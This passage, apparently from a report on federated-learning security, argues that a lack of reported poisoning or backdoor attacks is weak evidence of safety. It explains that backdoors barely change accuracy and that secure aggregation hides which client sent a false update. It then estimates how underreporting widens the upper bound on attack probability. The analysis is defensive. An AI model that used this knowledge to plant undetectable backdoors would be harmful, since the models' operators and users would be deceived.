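The lack of confirmed cases is weak evidence of safety because a successful attack could easily go unnoticed. Shejwalkar and colleagues point out that an operator whose model reaches 80% accuracy cannot know that it could have reached 85%. A backdoor leaves ordinary accuracy almost unchanged. Half of the platforms that Chen and colleagues surveyed support secure aggregation, which protects privacy by showing the server only the combined update. An operator who uses it cannot later find out which client sent a false update. Companies that discover an attack may prefer not to publish it.

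Estimating the probability of an attack requires an estimate of how many attacks operators detect and disclose, and platforms without any defence are probably the least likely to detect one. Suppose 100 systems run for a year and nobody reports an attack. If every attack were reported, the 95% upper confidence limit on a system's chance of being attacked in a year would be about 3%. If only one attack in 20 were reported, the limit would be 59%.
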